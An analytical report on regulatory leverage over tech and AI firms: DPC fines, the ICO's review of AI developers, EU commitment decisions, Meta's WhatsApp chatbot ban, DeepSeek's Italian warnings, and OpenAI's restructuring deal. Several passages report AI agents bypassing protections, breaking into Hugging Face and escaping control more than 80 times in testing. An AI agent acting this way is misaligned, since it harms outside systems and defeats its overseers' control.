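The figure makes the DPC look weaker than it is. Irish law does not let it collect a fine while the company is appealing, and even an uncontested fine needs a court's confirmation. Large companies appeal almost automatically. Unlike Clearview, they have offices and assets in Ireland, so they will have to pay any fines upheld on appeal. Delay still reduces the present value of the penalty. If Meta pays its €1.2 billion fine in 2029, six years after the decision, that would be equivalent to paying about €680 million at the time of the decision, assuming a 10% discount rate.

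The DPC still has reason to fine companies, because past penalties may make its later requests harder to ignore. When Meta agreed to pause its AI training in June 2024, the DPC had already fined it about €2.5 billion. X, whose only DPC fine had been €450,000 in 2020, refused a similar request that summer and gave way only in court. This contrast fits the idea but does not prove it, since these are only two companies and they differ in many other ways, including their owners' attitudes to regulators.

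### Ten developers and the ICO

The ICO has tried to influence the whole industry at once. It opened a series of consultations on generative AI in January 2024 and received more than 200 responses. That December, one of its executive directors reported "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data, in *Generative AI developers, it’s time to tell people how you’re using their information* (Almond, 2024).

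In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. It picked 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO wanted each developer to identify a lawful basis for training on personal data, explain what it was doing, let people exercise their rights, and show that its safeguards materially reduced the risk (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*).

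On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of the 11 companies had "made, or committed to make" changes. That phrase covers both completed and promised changes, and Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* shows why the difference matters.

| Company | Reported change | Notice or training practice? | Done or promised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes their data at each stage of developing a model | Notice | Done |
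| Apple | Will describe the purposes of its training data, its safety measures and its exclusion filters in its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment | Notice and internal documentation | Promised |
| Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI | Clearer information, stronger ways to exercise rights or tougher assessments of safeguards, without a public breakdown by company | Unclear | Unclear |

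Anthropic has changed its policy, and anyone can read the new version. It is useful to people who have never used Anthropic's products but whose data the company may have collected from the web. Apple's promise is harder to check. In a legitimate interests assessment, a company weighs its reasons for using personal data against the interests of the people concerned, and companies usually keep these assessments private. Apple could also describe its exclusion filters, as promised, without changing them or the way it trains its next model.

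The other kinds of change could go deeper. Stronger ways for people to exercise their rights might lead a developer to remove more people's data before training, and a tougher assessment might lead it to replace a weak safeguard. But these cannot count as observed changes in training practice without a company name and a date. The ICO says it is monitoring progress. It would help a good deal if it published what each developer had promised, by when, and whether the developer had done it.

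Even complete success might not make the training lawful. The ICO acknowledges that current training methods "present technical challenges" for compliance with UK data protection law, according to Privacy Laws & Business, and it has raised the problem with the government. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) adds that the ICO set out its position on whether a model itself may contain personal data. If it does, a person's right to have their data erased could apply to a trained model. Deleting one person's data from a finished model is very difficult, and a better privacy notice tells people about this problem but does not solve it.

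The ICO's engagement has sometimes affected training directly. LinkedIn suspended AI training on its UK members' data in September 2024 after the regulator raised concerns. In *ICO Statement on Generative AI Model Training*, the law firm RPC expected training to restart, possibly in an altered form, after further talks with the ICO. LinkedIn resumed training in November 2025, so the pause, like Meta's, clearly changed the company's practice but only temporarily.

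The ICO's claims about its own influence should be read with some caution. *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) credits the regulator's work with changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and says the estimated 18 million people in the UK who use AI will benefit, but many of them may never have used the products that changed. The ICO also did not specify which Microsoft product it meant. In May 2024 it had questioned the company about Recall, a feature that regularly takes screenshots, and Microsoft soon switched Recall off by default. Security researchers were publicly criticising the feature at the same time, so it is hard to know how much the ICO contributed.

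The ICO has now turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight. It has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, about recent tests and deployments. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections and gained access to outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Revised privacy notices would do little to prevent such breaches. The ICO's call for evidence on agents closed on 20 November 2026, and the regulator plans to use the responses in new guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI.

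The ICO's list of ten companies omits xAI. The ICO paused its supervision of xAI after opening formal investigations into it and X over Grok's use of personal data and its potential to produce harmful sexualised images and video. Those investigations were still under way in October. The ICO was probably right to escalate, but a programme that moves its most difficult company into a separate investigation can report changes at every company that remains. The ICO's result is therefore better read as changes at ten of 11 companies.

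## Commitments and fines from competition authorities

The ICO has not published what each of the ten AI developers promised it. Under EU competition law, the European Commission must publish the main terms of a company's proposed commitments and invite comments before accepting them. It has accepted commitments this way since 2004, including from Microsoft, and spent more than a year trying to reach a similar agreement with Google. These cases are old enough to show whether the promises lasted and whether anyone benefited.

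### From an offer to a binding decision

Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's competition enforcement law, sets out the procedure for a commitment decision:

1. The Commission tells the company what worries it, in a preliminary assessment or in a statement of objections, the formal charge sheet in a competition case.
2. The company offers commitments. The Commission cannot impose terms under this procedure, but it can refuse an offer, and the two sides often exchange several drafts.
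3. The Commission publishes a summary of the case and the offer, and gives outsiders at least a month to comment. Lawyers call this the market test.
4. If the final offer meets its concerns, the Commission makes it binding, usually for a fixed number of years. The decision states that there are no longer grounds for action. It does not state whether the company broke the law.
5. The Commission can reopen the case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its promise, or if the company supplied incomplete or misleading information.

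If the company breaks its promise, the Commission can fine it without deciding the questions that take years in an ordinary case, such as whether the company dominates a market and whether its conduct harmed competition. The maximum fine is 10% of yearly turnover, the same as for the original violation. The AI Act contains a similar power to make a developer's commitments binding.

The market test can improve an offer. Microsoft's 2025 commitments on Teams, its workplace chat and video software, required it to sell its Office suites without Teams at a lower price and to let rival products work better with its own. A&O Shearman note that Microsoft strengthened the package before the Commission accepted it. After rivals and customers commented, Microsoft increased the price gap between some suites with and without Teams by half.

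Companies value commitment decisions as much for avoiding a finding of violation as for avoiding a fine. Customers and rivals who sue for damages can rely on a Commission finding of violation, but after a commitment decision they have to prove the violation themselves.

### What the Commission can accept

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that a company can promise more than the Commission could have ordered. The case concerned De Beers, then the world's largest diamond trader, which had agreed to buy about half the output of Alrosa, Russia's main producer. The two companies jointly offered to reduce these sales in steps to a permanent cap. After outsiders criticised the offer in the market test, the Commission asked for the sales to end completely. De Beers agreed to this without Alrosa, and Alrosa lost its biggest customer when the Commission made the promise binding in 2006.

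A lower EU court sided with Alrosa because it considered a complete ban disproportionate when milder terms might have worked. The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that under Article 9 the Commission has to check only that the commitments meet its concerns and that the company has not offered something less burdensome that would meet them equally well. The Commission does not have to search for milder terms itself. A company that offers commitments accepts knowingly that they may go further than an order could.

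The court later gave third parties more protection. In 2020 it annulled a commitment decision that had accepted the film studio Paramount's promise not to enforce certain clauses in its television contracts. The Commission had not properly considered the rights of the French broadcaster Canal+, which had signed one of those contracts.

Wouter Wils, a competition lawyer and longtime Commission official, asked in a 2015 article whether commitment decisions had become "too much of a good thing". They save time and money, but they punish no one and do little to clarify the law for other companies. Wils wanted the Commission to weigh these drawbacks before accepting commitments. The economist Mario Mariniello, in *Commitments or prohibition?* (2014), worried more about the Commission's incentives. Companies seldom appeal against commitments they offered themselves, so judges seldom test the Commission's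 reasoning. The Commission therefore has less reason to build its cases carefully and can more easily pursue weak ones.

*Alrosa* narrowed what judges check even when someone does appeal, which made Mariniello's problem worse. His concern and Wils's imply opposite errors, since a commitment may be too lenient on a guilty company or too hard on an innocent one. The likelier error depends mostly on how much the company fears the alternative to a commitment. Microsoft and Google both had strong legal teams and ample money, so leniency was the bigger risk in their cases.

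### Two bargains with Microsoft

Microsoft negotiated its American consent decree after losing in court. In 2001 an appeals court upheld a finding that the company had illegally protected the monopoly of its Windows operating system, partly by obstructing the rival browser Netscape. The court overturned an order to split Microsoft in two, and the company then settled with the Justice Department and several states. A judge approved the decree in November 2002.

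The decree let computer makers hide Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser and promote rival software without retaliation. It also required Microsoft to disclose technical interfaces that its own programs used, and to license the protocols that Windows computers use to communicate with servers.

A technical committee of three software experts checked Microsoft's compliance. The company chose one member, the government chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and had to give it access to staff, documents and source code. The committee could investigate complaints and propose solutions, but the government could not use its findings as evidence in court.

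The committee mattered most for the protocols. Its engineers tested Microsoft's documentation by trying to build software from it, and found that much of it was incomplete or wrong. An ordinary written report would probably have recorded only that the documentation existed. Most of the decree was due to expire in November 2007, but the court and the parties extended it until May 2011, largely because of the poor documentation.

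Competitors made some concrete gains. In 2007, after Google complained that the search function in Windows Vista disadvantaged its desktop search program, Microsoft agreed to let users and computer makors choose a different default. The decree came too late for Netscape. Its owner, AOL, accepted $750 million from Microsoft in 2003 to settle a separate lawsuit and closed the browser division soon afterwards. Firefox and Chrome later took much of Internet Explorer's market. The decree may have helped them by stopping Microsoft from punishing computer makers that installed them, but both were also better products at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the decree contributed.

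Microsoft's agreement with the European Commission had no such committee. In December 2009 the company promised that for five years it would show European Windows users a screen where they could choose a browser. The screen appeared in March 2010, and by that November people had used it to download 84 million browsers.

For 14 months from May 2011, an updated version of Windows 7 failed to show the browser choice screen to about 15 million people who should have seen it. Microsoft blamed a technical error. The company was responsible for reporting on its own compliance, and during that time it had told the Commission that everything was in order. Joaquín Almunia, then the competition commissioner, later admitted that the Commission had been naive to rely on those reports.

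The failure provided good evidence that the screen worked. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reported that its daily downloads through the screen fell by 63% during the error, to a low of about 20,000, and recovered to about 50,000 after Microsoft fixed it. Mozilla estimated its total loss at six to nine million downloads. It was an interested party, but the fall and recovery match the dates of the error.

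In March 2013 the European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, the first fine for breaking a commitment decision. This was about €37 for each user who was not shown the browser choice screen, and around 1% of Microsoft's yearly revenue. The Commission imposed the fine less than eight months after opening the case, because it did not need to prove the original abuse. Microsoft had already repaired the screen in 2012, so the change in the product came from the commitment. The fine punished the breach and perhaps encouraged better checks elsewhere.

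### Google's three offers

The Commission opened an investigation into Google in November 2010. Its main concern was that Google showed its own specialised services, such as shopping results, more prominently than rivals' services. In April 2013, Google made its first formal offer, which was to label its own results more clearly and show links to three rivals nearby.

Competitors told the Commission that few people would click on those links. Google improved the links' appearance in October 2013, and in early 2014 it offered to display rivals' services in a way comparable to its own. Shopping rivals would have to bid for the space at auction. Almunia announced in February 2014 that this third offer met his concerns, but complainants objected strongly, and by September he had asked Google for more. His successor, Margrethe Vestager, gave up on commitments and sent Google a statement of objections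 in April 2015.

The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017 and gave it 90 days to treat rival shopping services equally. Google then opened all the advertising spaces in its shopping boxes to rival comparison services, and its own shopping unit had to bid for them on the same terms. The change was visible and went further than the three links Google had offered in 2013, but it kept the auction that rivals had disliked. Clicking on one of these advertisements normally took a shopper straight to a shop, so comparison sites could earn advertising revenue without gaining many visitors.

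The failed talks delayed relief for rivals by about two years. Rivals might have been better off with the third offer, which would have guaranteed them space in 2014, more than three years before the eventual remedy arrived. But the decision to fine Google also found that it had abused its position, which no commitment would have established. After the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's decision in September 2024, claimants could rely on that finding. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €572 million to two price comparison companies. Google said it would appeal.

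The market test therefore exposed weaknesses in the early offers, as it was supposed to. But it also gave competitors, who had an interest in harsher terms, a strong influence on whether there would be a deal.

### Fines under the Digital Markets Act

The EU passed the Digital Markets Act partly because cases like Google's took so long. The act gives the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, a fixed list of duties, so the Commission does not have to prove harm to competition in each case. In April 2025 the Commission imposed the first fines under the act, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta. Each was roughly 0.15% of the company's revenue in the previous year, far below the 10% maximum.

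Apple had restricted app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. In June 2025, as the compliance deadline expired, it let them advertise and link to such offers more freely, but it also introduced new fees that could reach 20% of a sale. Developers could reach customers more easily but saved much less than they had wanted. Apple appealed against the fine while still discussing the fees with the Commission.

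Meta was fined for making users in 2024 either pay for Facebook and Instagram or accept fully personalised advertising. In November 2024, five months before the fine, Meta had added a free option with less personalised advertisements. The Commission was not sure this was enough and warned that daily penalties might follow. In December 2025, the Commission announced that Meta would present users with a clearer choice from January 2026. Competing advertising businesses did not obviously gain, although Meta may have lost some of its advantage in targeting.

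In both cases the fine was a stage in a negotiation. It established that the earlier conduct was illegal, but the parties still had to work out what a legal product would look like. The orders to comply and the possibility of daily penalties gave the companies a reason to keep negotiating.

### DeepSeek's warnings in Italy

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law, which it used to obtain one of the first binding commitments from a developer of large AI models. The AGCM is separate from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority.

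In June 2025 the AGCM opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information (hallucinations). The chat window showed only a short English notice that the text was AI-generated and for reference only. DeepSeek offered commitments, and in January 2026 the AGCM announced that it had made them binding and closed the case without finding a violation.

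DeepSeek promised clearer and more prominent warnings in Italian, including in the chat itself. It also promised to train its staff on consumer law and to do technical work to reduce false outputs. It had 120 days to report on its progress, and a breach could bring a fine of up to €10 million.

Anyone with access to the chatbot can check the warnings. The technical promise is much harder to assess, because the number of false outputs depends on what people ask and changes with every new model. The AGCM accepted that no developer could eliminate false outputs. The agreement therefore gave users better information about the product but set no measurable target for its accuracy. It had no obvious benefit for competitors, but helping them was not the aim of a consumer case.

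DeepSeek cooperated even though the Garante's ban on it remained in force because the company had not engaged with data protection law. The most likely explanation is that adding a warning in Italian takes little effort, whereas showing a lawful basis for training on personal data could affect the whole model. A developer can thus cooperate with one authority and defy another, depending on what each requires.

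### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta's dispute over WhatsApp is about access to customers, and the authorities acted before deciding whether Meta had broken the law. Companies such as OpenAI had used WhatsApp's system for business customers to let people chat with their AI assistants. On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to exclude these companies, which would leave its own assistant, Meta AI, as the only one on WhatsApp. According to the Italian Competition Authority, the ban applied to newcomers immediately and to existing providers from 15 January 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* reports that OpenAI announced ChatGPT would leave WhatsApp.

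| Date | What the authority did | What Meta did next |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2025 | The AGCM announced an order to suspend the new terms in Italy | By 9 January, exempted Italian phone numbers |
| 9 February 2026 | The European Commission sent its first charge sheet and proposed interim measures | On 4 March, readmitted rivals in return for a fee |
| 15 April 2026 | The European Commission sent a second charge sheet, treating the fee as equivalent to a ban | On 12 May, suspended the fee for a month |
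| 9 June 2026 | The European Commission ordered free access | Said it would appeal, and did so in August |

Italy provides the clearest evidence that interim measures can change a company's conduct. The AGCM had been investigating Meta AI's place in WhatsApp since July 2025. It began a separate procedure for interim measures on 25 November and announced its order 29 days later (Italian Competition Authority, *A576*, 2025). *Meta sticks with AI chatbot ban, with carveout for Italy* (Hirst, 2026) reports that Meta then told chatbot companies they could keep serving Italian numbers but not others. The product and the planned date of the ban were the same in every country, but within the EU only Italy had an interim order, so it is hard to think of another reason for the exemption.

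Meta complied in a way that protected its position. From 16 February, it planned to charge developers $0.0691 for each AI reply to an Italian user (ChatAI, *Meta to Charge Developers for AI Chatbots on WhatsApp in Italy*, 2026). In its announcement, the AGCM had told Meta to suspend the terms that excluded rivals but had not mentioned prices.

Meta offered the Commission the same solution. Its March policy admitted rival chatbots to WhatsApp across Europe for a year to head off interim measures, according to Roya News' *Changes to "WhatsApp" for one year in Europe* (2026). The fee was $0.0625 per message, according to The Next Web's *Meta offers rival AI chatbots a limited free pass into WhatsApp*. A user who received 20 replies a day would therefore cost a chatbot company $37.50 a month, which few companies could afford for a free service. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, called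 the fee unsustainable for competitors, though she did not publish a calculation.

The second charge sheet led to a larger concession. Crofts (2026), in *WhatsApp suspends AI chatbot fee; opens door on EU talks*, reported that when Meta suspended the fee in May, the Commission said the suspension was equivalent to the measure it planned to impose, and that the two sides could now discuss commitments. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Offers AI Rivals in Europe Free WhatsApp Access* (2026) reported that Meta offered free access up to a message limit, with a charge above it. The talks did not produce a deal, and the Commission issued its order a few days before the free month was due to end.

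Meta's successive offers fit the economic model in which a company concedes the least that might stop the authority from going further. Meta replaced a ban with a fee, suspended the fee for a month, and then proposed a cap. Each concession came within four weeks of a charge sheet.

The Commission's order was more precise than the Italian announcement. Meta had five working days to restore, free of charge, the terms that applied before 15 October 2025 (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the Commission decides the case or until June 2029, whichever comes first. It also covers Italy, because the Commission had extended its investigation there in April.

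Meta objects that the Commission is letting OpenAI and "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free (Chan 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This is a fair point about OpenAI, which can easily reach people without WhatsApp, but it is weaker for smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke. It also does not explain why Meta first banned rivals outright instead of charging them. Meta argued that chatbots put technical pressure on its systems, but the Commission rejected this in its full decision, published on 20 October 2026 (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

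Rivals have so far gained a right of access to WhatsApp on the old terms, but it is less certain how much they have used it. Steptoe's legal analysis *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* noted after the five-day deadline passed that no one had publicly confirmed whether access was back. There are no public figures on how many people returned to a rival assistant. Some users had presumably switched to Meta AI or a separate app during the months of exclusion, and an order cannot easily bring them back.

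The order could also be overturned. Meta has challenged it at the EU's General Court, as *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) reports. The challenge does not automatically suspend the order, but the court can suspend an interim order while it hears a case. It did so in 2001, after the Commission had ordered the data company IMS Health to license its system for organising pharmaceutical sales data, and the Commission eventually withdrew that order. *A rare show of force* (Houthoff, 2026) suggests that this experience helped deter the Commission from using interim measures for almost two decades.

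Meta may find its conduct harder to defend than IMS Health did. Steptoe points out that an authority can more easily show abuse when a company withdraws access than when it refuses access from the start. But the Commission has shown only that Meta appears to have broken the law. It will need full proof to win the main case, and the investigation has no deadline.

### Were interim measures faster?

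The time from the formal start of a case to the first relevant change in the product varied enormously.

| Case | Start | Change | Time | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp in Italy | November 2025 | Exemption in January 2026 | 6 weeks | Interim order |
| WhatsApp elsewhere in Europe | December 2025 | Paid access in March 2026; free access in May | 3 and 5 months | Threat of an interim order |
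| DeepSeek's warnings | June 2025 | Promised in January 2026 | 7 months | Consumer law investigation |
| Meta's advertising choice | March 2024 | New option in November 2024 | 8 months | Threat of a fine and order |
| Apple's App Store links | March 2024 | New terms in June 2025 | 15 months | Fine and order |
| Microsoft's browser screen | January 2008 | Screen in March 2010 | 26 months | Commitment decision |
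| Google's shopping results | November 2010 | New auction in September 2017 | 82 months | Fine and order |

Interim measures, or the threat of them, were clearly the fastest. Most of the time saved came before the final decision. Google changed its shopping results about three months after its fine, and Apple changed its terms after about two, but the Commission had spent years on the Google case before the fine, partly on the failed commitments. An interim order let the authorities act on an apparent violation before fully proving it.

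The comparison favours interim measures partly because Meta had a simpler task. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, stressed that Meta only had to return to what it had been doing until January. Google had to design a new system, which would have taken longer under any tool. The authorities also chose the WhatsApp case for urgent treatment because they feared harm to competition that a later decision could not repair.

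Fines still contributed to the speed. Meta had to take an interim order seriously because ignoring it could have led to a fine of up to 10% of turnover, and it had already paid or contested several large European fines. A quick order from an authority that could not punish a breach would have had much less effect, as Clearview's response to its European orders suggests.

The Commission can rarely act this quickly, because it must show both an apparent violation and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The WhatsApp order was only its second such order under the 2003 regulation. The first, in October 2019, told the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity terms in contracts with makers of modems and television boxes. A year later Broadcom made commitments that were binding for seven years, and the Commission closed the case. Houthoff reports that a 2024 study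 found support for lowering the legal threshold, and expects the outcome of Meta's appeal to influence that debate.

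## Conditions attached to approval: OpenAI and two attorneys general

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure itself, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could each have gone to court to stop it. This gave them an easier way to influence the company than the European Commission had with Meta, which it could order to readmit rival chatbots only after showing an urgent risk of harm. The attorneys general obtained promises about who controls OpenAI and who can halt the release of a model, without fining the company or proving that it had broken the law.

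### Why OpenAI needed them

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit arm to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of both. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the board's control of the for-profit arm.

A nonprofit must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and attorneys general enforce that duty. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business in the state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Control of OpenAI was a valuable asset. The Markup (2025) reported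 that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen valued it at $30 billion or more in October 2024.

OpenAI also faced a deadline. The Japanese investor SoftBank was leading a $40 billion funding round, and could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. A lawsuit by an attorney general might therefore have hurt the company just by lasting past December, even if it eventually failed. Like an interim measure, such a delay directly threatened what OpenAI stood to gain.

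OpenAI also had some leverage, because it could leave California. Two weeks before the deal, its chief executive, Sam Altman, assured Attorney General Rob Bonta that the company would stay and expand there, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, lists the commitment to stay among the concessions Bonta won. The commitment is good for the state's economy but has little to do with safety or protecting a charity.

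### What OpenAI promised

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a "statement of no objection" on 28 October 2025 and published the commitments she had obtained in return. The terms obtained by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, are in a memorandum of understanding between his office and OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Both sides agreed to take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement alone.

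The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, plus special shares that let it choose the company's directors.

| Term | What OpenAI promised | Who can enforce it | What a breach would trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
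| Nonprofit control | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | The Foundation, as a shareholder; both attorneys general | A lawsuit, in which a court could restore the Foundation's rights |
| Safety mission first | On safety and security questions, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | The Foundation and perhaps other shareholders, under Delaware company law; both attorneys general | A lawsuit against the company or its directors |
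| Power to stop a release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model, even one within OpenAI's own risk limits | The Foundation, through a contract with the company; both attorneys general | A lawsuit if the company defied the committee; nothing if the committee chose not to act |
| Notice | 21 days' warning to California of certain major changes; advance notice to Delaware of significant governance changes | The attorney general entitled to the notice | A lawsuit, perhaps in time to stop the change |
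| Young users | OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" | California | A lawsuit in theory, but the wording sets no standard to measure against |

The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Bonta would have to persuade a court to order OpenAI to comply, and OpenAI would risk contempt only if it disobeyed that order. The memorandum gives no rights to members of the public, although OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit them. Shareholders may have standing to sue over the safety rule, but few investors would sue a company for putting their profits ahead of safety.

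The committee's power to stop a dangerous model is one of the hardest terms for OpenAI to breach. OpenAI must let the committee use that power, but the committee has no duty to use it, so OpenAI would still be keeping its promise if the committee approved every release.

The Foundation's control also has a gap, because it lasts only as long as the Foundation keeps its special shares, which its own board can decide to give up. California would get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consented to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the special shares or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Bonta could hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine the plan, but he would have no veto. Three weeks is a short time for this, given that Jennings took more than a year to review the restructuring.

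OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also give his office timely information about its operations. Jennings's office planned to monitor the company quarterly as well, according to Delaware Public Media (2025).

### What the attorneys general changed

OpenAI announced its original plan in December 2024. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, the plan was for an ordinary public benefit corporation and a separate nonprofit that would do philanthropic work with no explicit connection to AI safety. In May 2025, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Unlike in LinkedIn's case, outsiders can compare the two plans.

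The attorneys general were probably the main cause of the reversal. Jennings's office says it followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also acknowledged that the company had changed the plan in discussion with the two states. Taylor had some reason to flatter officials who would keep supervising OpenAI, but his account fits the company's need for their cooperation before SoftBank's deadline.

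Litigation is a weaker explanation. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued to stop the conversion, but in March 2025 a federal judge refused to block it while the case continued, so no court had forced OpenAI to change course by May. The lawsuit still added to the risk and gave other critics arguments to use. When critics petitioned Bonta to intervene, OpenAI (2025) told him in a letter that Musk was already making some of the same legal arguments in court.

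Public pressure is harder to separate from the attorneys general's own influence, because campaigners aimed much of it at them. The campaigners did not get everything they asked for. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen urged the two officials to reject the revised plan too, but they let it go ahead.

The safety terms in the October documents are easier to trace to the attorneys general, but they preserved an existing safeguard rather than adding one. OpenAI's board had given the committee its oversight role in September 2024. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, said the agreements largely confirmed the authority it already had, according to SecurityWeek. The attorneys general kept the committee inside the nonprofit, kept its chair off the company's board, and made OpenAI warn California before materially changing the committee's powers. These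 terms still matter because a company can quietly withdraw a power that it gave voluntarily.

The promise about teenagers added the least, because the memorandum committed OpenAI only to "continue" its efforts. On 5 September 2025, while the restructuring was still under review, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board about reports of how ChatGPT interacted with children, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI had announced its parental controls three days earlier, so the letter cannot have caused them.

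### The first year

OpenAI met at least one promise that had a deadline. The memorandum gave it a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. The critics' website *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, treats this as the bare minimum, since the Foundation's other nine directors also sit on the company's board.

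That overlap supports the main objection to the deal. Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. For the Foundation to overrule the company, most of its directors would have to overrule a board on which they also serve. To address this conflict, the memorandum provides for annual training on the directors' separate duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps to provide. Experts who spoke to CalMatters for San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* also saw several ways the business could end up in charge.

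Jennings replied that the safeguards were sufficient and that she would enforce them. "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit," she told Delaware Public Media, adding that Bonta would too. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, objected that the officials could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

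Some criticisms go further than the memorandum's text supports. *OpenAI Report Card* says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the safety committee properly, but the memorandum contains no such term. Not For Private Gain had doubted that a handful of part-time directors could do the committee's job, a reasonable worry that the missing term makes more serious. *OpenAI Report Card* also objects that OpenAI dropped references to safety from its mission statement. The memorandum protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so changing the wording elsewhere would not necessarily breach it.

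There is no public record of the committee using its power to stop a release. The best chance to see it at work came after OpenAI's experimental agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI said the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident (Fortune, 2026). In August the company paused some training and kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes these as the company's own decisions.

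In September OpenAI also delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The public explanation did not mention the committee. Its members may have privately insisted on the delay, or staff may have acted because they knew the committee could overrule them. OpenAI does not have to publish the committee's decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee's power has any effect.

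### The lawsuit and the limits of approval

Both attorneys general opened investigations within about a year of clearing the restructuring. Bonta announced his in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Jennings's office had also subpoenaed the company. There is no public sign that she has sued.

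Bonta sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. He named both the company and the Foundation as defendants, although his own agreement had relied on the Foundation to keep the company safe. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

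Bonta brought the case under California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than under the memorandum. This was probably sensible, because the memorandum mostly governs who makes decisions at OpenAI, while the general laws apply to what the company did and allow civil penalties.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told Bonta's office it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the complaint's allegation is true, the memorandum's regular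 meetings and promise of timely information did not give the office what it needed. Bonta has not publicly accused OpenAI of breaching that promise.

The attorneys general had far more leverage before they cleared the deal. In October 2025 they could put up to $20 billion of funding at risk by going to court. Bonta's lawsuit seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both defendants, the penalty would be about $400,000. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits and change its practices, but he must prove his case first, and OpenAI can keep operating in the meantime.

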